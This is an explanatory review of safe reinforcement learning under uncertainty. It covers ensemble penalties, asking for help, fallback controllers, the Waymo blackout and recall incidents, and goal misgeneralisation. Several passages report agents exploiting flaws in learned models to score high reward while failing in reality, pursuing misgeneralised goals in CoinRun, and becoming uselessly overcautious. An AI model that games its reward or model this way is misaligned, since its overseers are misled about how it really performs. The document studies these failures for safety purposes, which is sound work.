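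Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, show that the penalty can be too small or too large. They trained walking policies for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using an ensemble of five and a MOPO-style penalty weighted by λ. Setting λ to 1 worked. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards inside the learned model by exploiting its mistakes, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or more, the robot mostly stood still or made small, useless movements.

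The value that made the agent reckless and the value that made it useless therefore differed by only a factor of four, and Li and colleagues warn that the right value may change with the task. An engineer has to try several values and count both accidents and completed tasks for each. These trials must take place outside the learned model, because the reckless policies looked good inside it.

In simulation, methods with no uncertainty penalty managed an arm-reaching task when the data covered it well, but the walking robots they controlled fell and collided. Li and colleagues also trained a policy on about an hour of recordings from the real ANYmal D and ran it on the robot. This test goes well beyond a simulated pole, but the recordings came from an expert controller that never fell, so the policy had to stay within a narrow range of good behaviour. The test does not show what the policy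 would do after a hard push.

### Learning caution from doubt about the reward

The methods so far make an agent cautious when it is unsure what will happen next. An agent can also be unsure how good or bad an outcome would be. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) studies this second kind of doubt in agents that are not told which actions are safe.

In the simplest task, the agent saw a handwritten digit and chose among eleven actions. Ten were guesses at the digit, with a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, called "asking for help", always gave a reward of 0.25. After training, the agent saw pictures of clothing.

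The method trains many neural networks to predict the reward. It repeatedly draws *N* of them, finds the *k* that give the current policy the lowest value, and improves the policy's value under those *k*. Suppose an agent is shown a picture of a boot and can either answer "3" or take a certain reward of 0.25. Three networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 for answering "3". The average is about 0.37, so an agent that maximizes the average prediction would answer "3". An agent that plans for the lowest prediction would expect 0 from that answer and take the 0.25 instead.

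With a separate policy for each image, based on the worst of 20 networks, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, but only 2% of familiar digits. An agent that followed a single network asked for help on less than 2% of clothing images. The 20-network agent asked for help only 29% of the time when one policy had to cover all the clothing images at once.

The agent's caution depended on its training. When the networks were trained on only 1% of the digit images, planning for the worst case did not make the agent ask for help more often. The networks had too few examples to learn that asking for help always gives the same reward, so the agent could not identify it as the safe choice. A designer who adds a "call the attendant" action to the warehouse cart should therefore ensure the agent uses it often enough in training to learn its reward.

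The researchers also built a small driving game in which obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training and then on the road during testing. The cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while the ordinary ones drove at nearly full speed. Some of the networks had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and planning for the worst case gave those networks more influence.

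Mohammedalamen and colleagues introduce the problem using the example of a car driving on snow for the first time, but their method would handle only part of this case. It assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state, and on snow the brakes no longer work as expected. The method also needs a list of every possible state, which is practical for a small game but not for a real car.

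### Different responses to different kinds of uncertainty

More caution is not always the right response. If a robot arm's sensors are noisy, moving more gently does not improve the readings. *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two separate signals for a simulated arm. The first measures how far the current readings are from normal ones, and when it is high, the system cleans up the readings. The second measures how far the arm's actual movement differs from an ensemble's prediction, and when it is high, the system reduces each action by 30%.

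The arm had to lift a cube. The researchers added sensor noise, doubled the cube's mass, or did both, and ran 1,000 attempts for each combination of method and condition. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Response | Normal | Noisy sensors | Heavier cube | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Always clean the readings | 97.4 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 57.3 |
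| Always weaken the actions | 88.6 | 58.4 | 78.3 | 50.2 |
| Do both when either signal is high | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Match the response to the signal | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

With the heavier cube, merging the signals was worse than doing nothing, because the system kept cleaning readings that were already accurate. Always acting gently also lowered the success rate from 100% to 88.6% when nothing was wrong, because the weakened arm sometimes failed to complete a difficult grasp.

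The result for noisy sensors would probably be worse on a real robot. To clean a reading, the system had the simulator apply fresh noise to the arm's true state five times, then averaged the results. A real robot does not have access to its true state, and a badly calibrated sensor would repeat the same error in all five readings. Kumar and colleagues suggest using a conventional filter instead, which would need to be tested separately.

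The researchers call the first signal aleatoric, but it measures distance from normal readings. An accurate reading from an unfamiliar position would also raise it, and the system would then try to correct that reading. With a threshold based on stored data, the second signal was high in more than 98% of normal steps, so the researchers had to reset the threshold using a 300-step run of the working arm.

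Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) respond to aleatoric uncertainty differently in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a simulated car to cross junctions that have no traffic lights. The car estimates how widely its return could vary in the bad cases, and brakes to a stop if this estimate is higher than it was in 90% of earlier test moments.

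At 75% of maximum traffic, this guard raised the success rate from 73.5% to 76.1%, while the average reward fell from 0.590 to 0.571. At full traffic, success rose from 60.7% to 67.2% and reward from 0.362 to 0.399, but the car still failed at about a third of crossings. Running out of time counted as a failure, so a car could not score well by refusing to cross. Success rates varied between runs by about five percentage points, which makes the smaller gain, at 75% traffic, uncertain.

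When their aleatoric signals were high, the arm kept moving at full strength and the car stopped. Both responses make sense because the uncertainty had different sources. The arm's uncertainty came from its sensors, and better readings could reduce it. The car's came partly from traffic hidden around a corner, which averaging readings would not reveal. To choose a response, a designer therefore has to know what is causing the uncertainty and whether the response would help, not just whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

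### An agent that never learns

A cautious agent can remain uncertain about a safe plan because it never tries it. Suppose plan A is a trip down a new aisle and plan B is the cart's usual route. With β at 5, the usual route scores 85 and the new aisle scores 80, so the cart always takes the usual route. It therefore collects no data about the new aisle, and the uncertainty stays at 4. If a few supervised trips cut the uncertainty to 2, the new aisle would score 90 and the cart would start using it.

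Agents that are meant to explore seek out uncertainty rather than avoid it. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses disagreement between predictions to guide a planner towards observations that would reduce that disagreement. This is sensible in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless, but dangerous on a machine that can hurt someone.

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, look for a middle way, in which the agent stays inside a known region and gradually enlarges it. Their system starts with some recorded data and a definition of failure, then repeats a cycle:

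1. It trains an ensemble of dynamics models on all the data so far.
2. Inside those models, it trains a filter to keep the system away from both failures and states where the models are uncertain.
3. It trains a policy whose actions must pass through the filter. If the filter rejects an action, it substitutes the closest one that it accepts.
4. It adds the new data from the real environment, which makes the models certain about a larger region and lets the next filter permit more.

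The filter also receives a small penalty for being restrictive. Without this penalty, the filter still worked, but the policy performed worse.

Eisele and colleagues tested the system on a version of the cart-and-pole task in which the cart had to travel to a goal at the edge of its permitted range, far from the initial data. Over ten random seeds, no run failed more than once in training. On this task and a simulated walking robot, the system had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods they compared it with, though a similar learner with no safety mechanism earned more reward on both. On the walking robot, which has 17 readings instead of four, the known region grew less and performance levelled off. They name this as a limitation, and it is a serious one because most real machines have more than 17 readings.

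Too much protection during training can also leave an agent unprepared. Abouelazm and colleagues let a rule-based driver take over whenever a driving agent was uncertain during training, then tested the agents without help. At the lower traffic level, agents trained without help succeeded in 67.0% of crossings, compared with 73.5% for those that had help available for half of training and 64.2% for those that had it available for three-quarters.

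### Reducing excessive caution

Caution is also wasted if the uncertainty score rises in harmless states. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a score that rises in every odd-looking scene may cause constant interventions, and recommends comparing uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar states with uncertainty just before a safety violation. If the two are about the same, changing β will not help, because any penalty large enough to prevent the violations will also keep the agent out of the harmless states.

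Another approach is to be pessimistic only where it matters. Many safe-learning methods use a *safety critic*, a network that predicts how much harm, or "cost", will follow an action. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the danger, so that its mistakes tend to be on the safe side. But a policy improves by comparing the predicted costs of slightly different actions. If the critic rates them all as very dangerous, the policy cannot learn which ones are safer.

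*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) varies the amount of pessimism. It calculates an uncertainty *u* for each recorded action and sets the strength of the upward push to log(1 + *u*), doubled if the predicted cost is above average. A familiar, low-cost action with a *u* of 0.1 gets a push of about 0.1, while an unfamiliar, high-cost one with a *u* of 10 gets about 4.8. For one task, the paper compares each critic's map of the hazards with the true map. The error in the map's slopes, which determine the direction the policy moves, was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 0.10 for the paper's own.

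The effect on behaviour was smaller. These are the results for three of the six simulated tasks, with the reward first and the cost second:

| Task | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a goal (CarGoal2) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| Press buttons (CarButton1) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
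| Run within a speed limit (HalfCheetah) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The paper's main claim is that the method reduces safety violations by about 40%. That figure matches the button task, where the method's cost was 6.01, compared with 9.50 for an agent with no safety critic. Both of the other critics had slightly lower costs there, but the new method earned more reward. This is better evidence that it reduces excessive caution than that it makes agents safer. In the driving task it did better on both reward and cost, though its cost was only 4% below the conservative critic's and varied by far more than that between runs.

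The published results also give a number beside each task that appears to be the cost limit. If so, the new method exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks, including all three in the table.

After each update, the method fills in the costs of the most uncertain cases from the nearest cases where the critic's uncertainty is low. This step made costs lower and steadier in most of the tests, but it needs particular care in a high-risk setting because it reduces the measured uncertainty without any new observation. If a narrow hazard lies between two safe, familiar regions, the critic may learn to rate the hazard as safe too, and the agent will then have no reason to avoid it.

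## How to hand over to a fallback controller or a person

After an alarm, the system can slow down, stop, switch to a simpler controller or ask a person, and it often needs more than one of these. The choice depends mainly on how long the system can wait.

### Choosing a fallback

Slowing down leaves the policy in control but gives sensors, software and people more time. It is useful when the cause of the uncertainty may soon pass, such as glare on a camera. It doesn't help if the policy's actions are wrong at any speed, and an aircraft that flies too slowly will stall.

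A stopped machine can still be a hazard, even though stopping is easy to test. Self-driving car engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it cannot finish its trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith wants the definition to set a minimum standard of safety. On the industry's scale of automation, a level 3 car relies on a person as its fallback and a level 4 car does not. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not.

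A simpler controller follows fixed rules that engineers can analyse in advance, but it has to take over while it can still recover. Suppose a simple controller can right a pole that leans up to 8 degrees and is falling at 10 degrees per second, and that the switch takes 0.1 seconds. Then

latest angle for the switch = 8 − (10 × 0.1) = 7 degrees.

An alarm at 7.5 degrees would come too late. The system also needs a rule for giving control back to the policy. If the policy resumed at 6.9 degrees, the two controllers might keep swapping, so a designer might leave the fallback in control until the pole has stayed within 2 degrees of upright for several seconds.

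A person can deal with situations that nobody programmed for, but is the slowest fallback, because the request has to reach someone who is free, and that person has to understand the problem and respond. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a message typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US operations centre, and 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. During the half-second round trip to a centre abroad, a car at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres, not counting the time the operator needs to think. Waymo's remote assistants therefore don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. They answer questions, and the car's software can reject their advice.

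| Machine | How long it can wait | First response | Role for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Seconds while moving, much longer once parked out of traffic | Slow down and pull over | Advise on how to continue |
| Aircraft | Seconds without a working controller; with one, as long as the fuel lasts | Switch to a conventional autopilot that holds a safe speed and height | Choose where to land, or take over |
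| Fusion plasma | Milliseconds | Start an automatic shutdown that engineers planned in advance | Investigate afterwards |
| Sepsis patient | Often hours, but minutes if blood pressure is collapsing | Keep the treatment a doctor last approved | Choose the next dose |

If the fallback is to keep a patient on the old dose, it needs a time limit. A dose that was right at noon may be dangerous by two o'clock if the patient's blood pressure has risen, so the software should call a doctor at once and keep the old dose only until the doctor responds.

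### Why an agent cannot simply stop asking

An agent that asks a person about everything saves no work, so designers want it to ask less as it learns. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) worked out when this is safe. In their model, the agent receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The agent never observes these chances, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

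The first result is that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help shrinks towards zero as runs get longer, the probability that the agent causes a catastrophe approaches 100% in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one. To avoid this, an agent in general has to keep asking at a constant rate.

The proof constructs a problem in which each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is cut into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen at random for that section, is perfectly safe. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and most dangerous in the middle. The mentor's answer in one section therefore gives the agent no information about the others. With more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most sections, and it guesses wrong about half the time.

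Take a run of a million steps with 10,000 questions and 100,000 sections. If risk can change as fast as the input does, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 400,000. At least nine-tenths of the sections never receive a question, so the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions. The chance of no catastrophe is about

exp(−450,000/400,000) ≈ 0.32, or 32%.

In a run of a billion steps with a million questions, the agent asks on 0.1% of steps instead of 1%. With about 32 million sections, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 2%.

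### The assumptions that make asking work

Plaut and colleagues then proved that an agent can become safe and self-sufficient under some further assumptions. The mentor has to be competent, because the agent only learns to be nearly as safe as the mentor. The researchers suggest that if an application has no mentor that is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should use AI for it.

Knowledge also has to transfer between similar situations, an assumption they call *local generalisation*:

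extra risk from copying the mentor's action in a similar case ≤ *L* × distance between the cases,

where *L* is a fixed number. If ignoring a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot in the same place is probably safe too. With *L* at 0.01 per millimetre, the extra risk would be at most 0.001. The agent doesn't need to know *L*, but it does need to measure how far a new case is from earlier ones.

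Finally, the mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough for a standard method to learn. The random sections in the negative result break this assumption, because the pattern becomes more complicated as the run gets longer.

The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It occasionally asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of any policy that disagrees with the mentor. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every recorded case in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

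The proof works by limiting two quantities separately:

total extra risk ≤ number of mistakes × largest cost of one mistake.

The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits the harm from each one by letting the agent act alone only when the mentor took the same action in a similar case. For longer runs, the designer sets a stricter distance limit, which makes each mistake less harmful. The number of questions to the mentor stays manageable because only so many widely separated cases fit into a limited space.

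For inputs with a single measurement, the theory's formulas give these figures if constants and logarithms are left out:

| Steps in the run | Mistakes | Largest cost of one mistake | Total extra risk | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 3% |

The agent makes more mistakes in the longer run, but the total risk still falls.

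### Extension to irreversible environments

The first paper's guarantee covers only avoiding catastrophe. A useful agent also has to earn reward, and its actions affect which situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research, 2026) extends the guarantee to cover both.

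A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. Trial and error cannot solve this, because the first wrong try is permanent. Many earlier theories avoid the problem by resetting the agent after each attempt or by assuming that it can recover from anything. Others measure only how well an agent does in whatever situation it has reached, so one that has ruined its prospects can still count as successful. The new result compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows their own path.

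The proof has three steps:

1. Take a learning method that sees the right answer every time, and convert it into one that asks only occasionally.
2. Add the rule about asking in unfamiliar situations, which turns it into a method that avoids catastrophe.
3. Show that any method with a general guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The third step works because the guarantee must hold for every danger that fits the assumptions, which forces the agent to stay close to the mentor's behaviour in general. Safety alone would not necessarily make the agent productive. The agent's average shortfall in reward per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both fall towards zero, with no resets.

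These theorems show that asking for help can work even when errors are permanent, but they don't yet provide a practical controller. They guarantee only a slow fall in the rate of asking. For the pole's four readings, halving that rate takes about 262,000 times as many steps under the first paper's formula, and about 1,000 times as many under the second paper's improved formula for avoiding catastrophe. With 100 readings, the multiplier in the improved formula has 61 digits. An agent may do better in practice than these worst-case limits. The first paper's method also has to update a very large collection of candidate policies.

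Both papers leave open whether existing detectors measure the right kind of distance. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, for example, the camera images looked familiar although the physics had changed. The mentor in the model answers every question immediately, but real operators cannot always do so.

### Tests of learning when to ask

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for comparing practical methods to "yield and request control" (YRC). At each step, a program decides whether a trained agent (the "novice") or an expert chooses the action, so the novice can regain control after giving it up. The novice trains on one set of tasks and then faces unfamiliar ones, such as larger mazes or harder video-game levels. It never practises with the expert beforehand.

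The score is the reward minus a penalty for each step the expert controls. Suppose an expert typically earns 10 points in 100 steps, or 0.1 per step, and the penalty is 40% of that, or 0.04. A program that hands over control for 50 steps and earns 9 points then scores 9 − 50 × 0.04 = 7. The researchers repeated the tests with different penalties because the cost of an expert's time varies.

They chose settings without the expert by running a rehearsal on the training tasks, in which a deliberately undertrained agent stood in for the novice and the fully trained novice stood in for the expert. Methods that used this rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments, which were grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot-arm tasks.

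The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. No method was best in more than three environments, and most performed much worse than a program that had trained with the real expert on the test tasks. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods based on the novice's action scores significantly outperformed a learned detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19 environments.

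This doesn't show that action probabilities reliably measure what an agent knows, since the comparison included only one type of detector and asking at random also did well. Random asking is especially unsuitable where a single step is critical, because an agent that asks at random on 30% of steps has a 70% chance of acting alone on the step where an error would be permanent. The benchmark's experts were also programs that responded instantly, with the same charge for every request.

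### One robot and one operator

A person's help is also not always useful. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (November 2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained a robot to take into account whether a request for help would achieve anything. The robot explores an area by itself, and an operator can redirect it by placing a point on a map. They trained its alert policy offline on 134 simulated missions. As the policy's network learned when to alert the operator, it also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much the operator's help would add.

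The researchers compared the learned policy with a fixed rule that raised an alert when the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in over 12 seconds, or explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In simulation, robots with the learned policy explored 232 square metres with expert-like help and 217 with novice-like help, compared with 199 and 190 under the fixed rule. To check that the help itself mattered, the researchers replayed 40 situations with and without it, and robots explored 7.7 square metres more on average with help.

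Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors, in three ten-minute sessions each. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it all the time.

| Average result | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
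| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned policy interrupted people less and got more done. Recovery after an alert took 11 seconds instead of 14, but that difference was not statistically significant, and participants did not trust the robot measurably more.

This is good evidence about using an operator's attention efficiently, but weaker evidence about safety. A robot stuck behind a rock can wait for help, and the training rewards accounted for exploration and useful alerts but not damage. Most participants were novices, and the study covered only one type of mission, with one robot per operator. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the case where several robots need one operator's attention.

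### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's large fleet of driverless cars faced that case on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding and waits until someone answers.

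In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gives this timeline:

- About noon: the first traffic lights fail. For several hours, the cars have no notable trouble with them.
- About 3 pm: Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power.
- About 5 pm: confirmation requests rise well above normal, and assistants take longer to answer. Some cars wait at dark intersections and add to the congestion.
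- About 5:55 pm: Waymo suspends its service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars. It resumes service the next day, except where the power is still out.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they worked in smaller outages. This time, a spike in requests created a backlog.

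Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure counts stops, and some cars stopped more than once, so some news reports were wrong to describe it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company had at first declined to give the regulator a number.

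The delays also affected emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars obstructed responders. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) explains that a state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds.

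### What outside critics said

Early commentators suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, but Waymo later blamed the number of requests. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. None of them blamed a reinforcement learning policy. Each car was following a cautious rule, and the fleet got into trouble because too many cars needed a person at once.

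Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that the outage was foreseeable. "California loses power all the time," Cummings said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Cummings and Koopman both think companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

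Smith suggests that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse. Some images from that evening show Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for poor communication. Its representatives said they had not cancelled trips immediately because they wanted passengers to reach their destinations safely. They also said Waymo's cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers do. That is an important benefit, but the crash rate doesn't include harm from a delayed ambulance.

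### Five hundred vehicles and twenty operators

An invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. A company has 500 vehicles on the road and 20 remote operators, who each take one minute to answer a request. On a normal day, each vehicle asks for help once every two hours, so the operators receive 250 requests an hour and could answer 1,200. If the requests are independent, the chance that all 20 operators are busy at a given moment is about 1 in 50 million.

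Then the traffic lights fail, and each vehicle sends a request after every 10 minutes of driving. The 500 vehicles now send requests at a rate of 3,000 an hour, but the operators can still clear only 1,200, so the backlog starts to grow by 30 requests a minute.

It doesn't grow forever, because a waiting vehicle makes no new requests. The operators release 20 vehicles a minute, and each drives for 10 minutes before asking again. In the long run,

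vehicles driving = 20 × 10 = 200

vehicles at a standstill = 500 − 200 = 300.

About 190 vehicles are stopped after 10 minutes and 285 after half an hour. Each request eventually takes 15 minutes, including 14 spent waiting for an operator. Although each stop is a precaution, together they block up to 300 places in the city.

| Change | Vehicles at a standstill in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 300 of 500 |
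| 40 operators instead of 20 | 100 of 500 |
| A message to the whole fleet cuts requests to one per vehicle every 30 minutes | About 17 of 500 |
| The company takes 300 vehicles off the road | About 20 of 200 |

Removing the need for most questions helps more than doubling the staff. False alarms lengthen the queue because each takes up an operator's time.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for some 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 25 in the example. Whether that is enough also depends on how often the cars request help. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how often their cars do so, and none disclosed a figure, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

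### Planning for causes that affect every agent at once

The staffing calculation for a normal day fails because it treats requests for help as independent. Vehicles that run the same software tend to become uncertain under the same conditions, so many may request help at once. Engineers should therefore size the fallback for the worst shared condition they can foresee, such as a blackout, a flood or a faulty software update.

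The event that makes many vehicles need help at once can also damage the fallback. The blackout cut power to Waymo's own facilities while its cars needed more help, and an earthquake might also cut the mobile network. A vehicle therefore needs a safe action that requires no reply. If nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds, it could pull over out of the way, provided it has enough information to do so safely. Dispatchers should deal first with vehicles that block others, and emergency services need a phone line that doesn't depend on the same overloaded staff.

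A single answer can serve many vehicles if the company recognises early that their requests have a common cause. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and the company can mark an area as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such an area no longer need to contact remote assistance about dark lights.

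This removes the bottleneck, but an error in the shared instruction would affect every car. During the blackout, for example, police officers directed traffic at some intersections, where treating the dark signal as a four-way stop would be wrong. Each car still needs to recognise exceptions and respond to them.

A fix for dark traffic signals also does little when something else makes many cars request help at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that a storm flooded streets in the city in November 2026 and several Waymo cars got stuck. The company paused its service again. An alert for any unusual rise in help requests would cover more of these events than one that counts questions about traffic lights. Engineers can test the alert by making a large part of a simulated fleet request help at the same moment, with half the operators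 unavailable.

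## What to do about errors the agent makes confidently

Alarms, cautious planning and requests for help all depend on a signal that the agent is in an unfamiliar situation. Some errors give no such signal. The agent may have learned the wrong goal, its reward may have left out a hazard, or a situation may look like one it knows but call for a different action. The uncertainty score can then stay low while the agent does harm, just as the score stays low for any familiar danger. Protection against these errors has to come from limits on what the agent may do, from proofs about the policy, or from training that exposes the mistake before release.

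### An agent that learned the wrong goal

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The standard example comes from the video game CoinRun. The agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, and in training the coin is always at the far right of the level. "Get the coin" and "run to the far right" therefore earn the same reward. When researchers put the coin in the middle, the agent jumps over it and continues to the right-hand wall.

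Longer training on the same levels does not help, because the reward is the same whether the agent learns to run right or to reach the coin. An ensemble may not help either. Suppose running right is easier to learn, so that 99 networks in 100 learn it. If five networks learn independently, there is about a 95% chance (0.99^5) that all five learn to run right and agree that the agent should ignore the coin.

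An agent can learn to make confident errors without anyone intending it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that was rewarded only for its own visits to a set of marked places in the right order. A partner program that knew the order sometimes led the way, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. The researchers then introduced partners that moved at random or visited the places in the worst possible order. Following these partners earns penalties, however skilfully the agent does it.

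### A hazard missing from the reward

An agent can also learn exactly what its reward describes and still be dangerous. Suppose the warehouse cart earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1 for each second it takes. Dropping a pallet in front of a fire exit takes 40 seconds and earns 60 points. Using the proper bay takes 44 seconds and earns 56. Each delivery confirms these figures, so the cart becomes more certain of its correct estimates. The models in a dynamics ensemble will also agree with each other, because they correctly predict where the pallet will end up, but nothing the agent estimates includes the danger of blocking the exit.

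In other cases the designer knows about the hazard, but it is not clear from the agent's inputs. On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the physics changed while the images looked normal. Similarly, an empty freeway lane is usually a good place to drive, but a row of cones beside it may mean that people are working there.

### Asking for help after the mistake

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could correct a wrong goal. They trained one CoinRun agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and a second, the expert, on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved, and at each step a rule determined whether it asked the expert for an action.

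Five of the rules used the agent's action scores or probabilities. One of these, for example, asked for help when the probability of the top action was unusually low. Two other rules used a separate detector of unusual observations. One version received the game image, and the other received the agent's *internal representation*, the list of numbers its network computes from the image just before choosing an action. Another rule asked for help at random.

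Every rule did better than no help. But under the five rules based on actions, the agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin itself. Random asking clearly beat all five and did about as well as the two detectors. According to the paper's abstract, methods based on the agent's internal state wait until a mistake has happened. That fits the action-based rules, but not the detector that used the internal representation. With that detector, the agent asked throughout the level, and its requests had no connection with the coin.

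To find out why, the researchers trained two more programs on the levels with moved coins to learn the best times to ask. The program that received the image asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. The agent's network had probably discarded information about the coin, since running right had always been enough. If so, no alarm threshold on that representation could have revealed the error.

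This is early evidence from one game and one training method, with an expert program that gave one action at a time. Asking for help at random also did well in YRC-Bench, a later benchmark by an overlapping team, but that benchmark tested unfamiliar tasks in general rather than wrong goals. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers agents that set themselves targets and then plan how to reach them. It argues that adding a component to evaluate each target and reject bad ones reduces the pursuit of wrong goals.

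### Waymo's closed-lane recalls

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes in 2026, and the company issued two recalls. Since Waymo owns the cars, a recall means that it changes their software or restricts where they drive. Its filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, gives the details of the June recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents:

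- On 11 April one car, and on 19 April five more, drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix.
- On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

Twelve of the 13 happened on just two days, a sign that cars with the same software can share a mistake.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognized construction zones better and gave them more priority over other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in such a zone, which is a response to uncertainty. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

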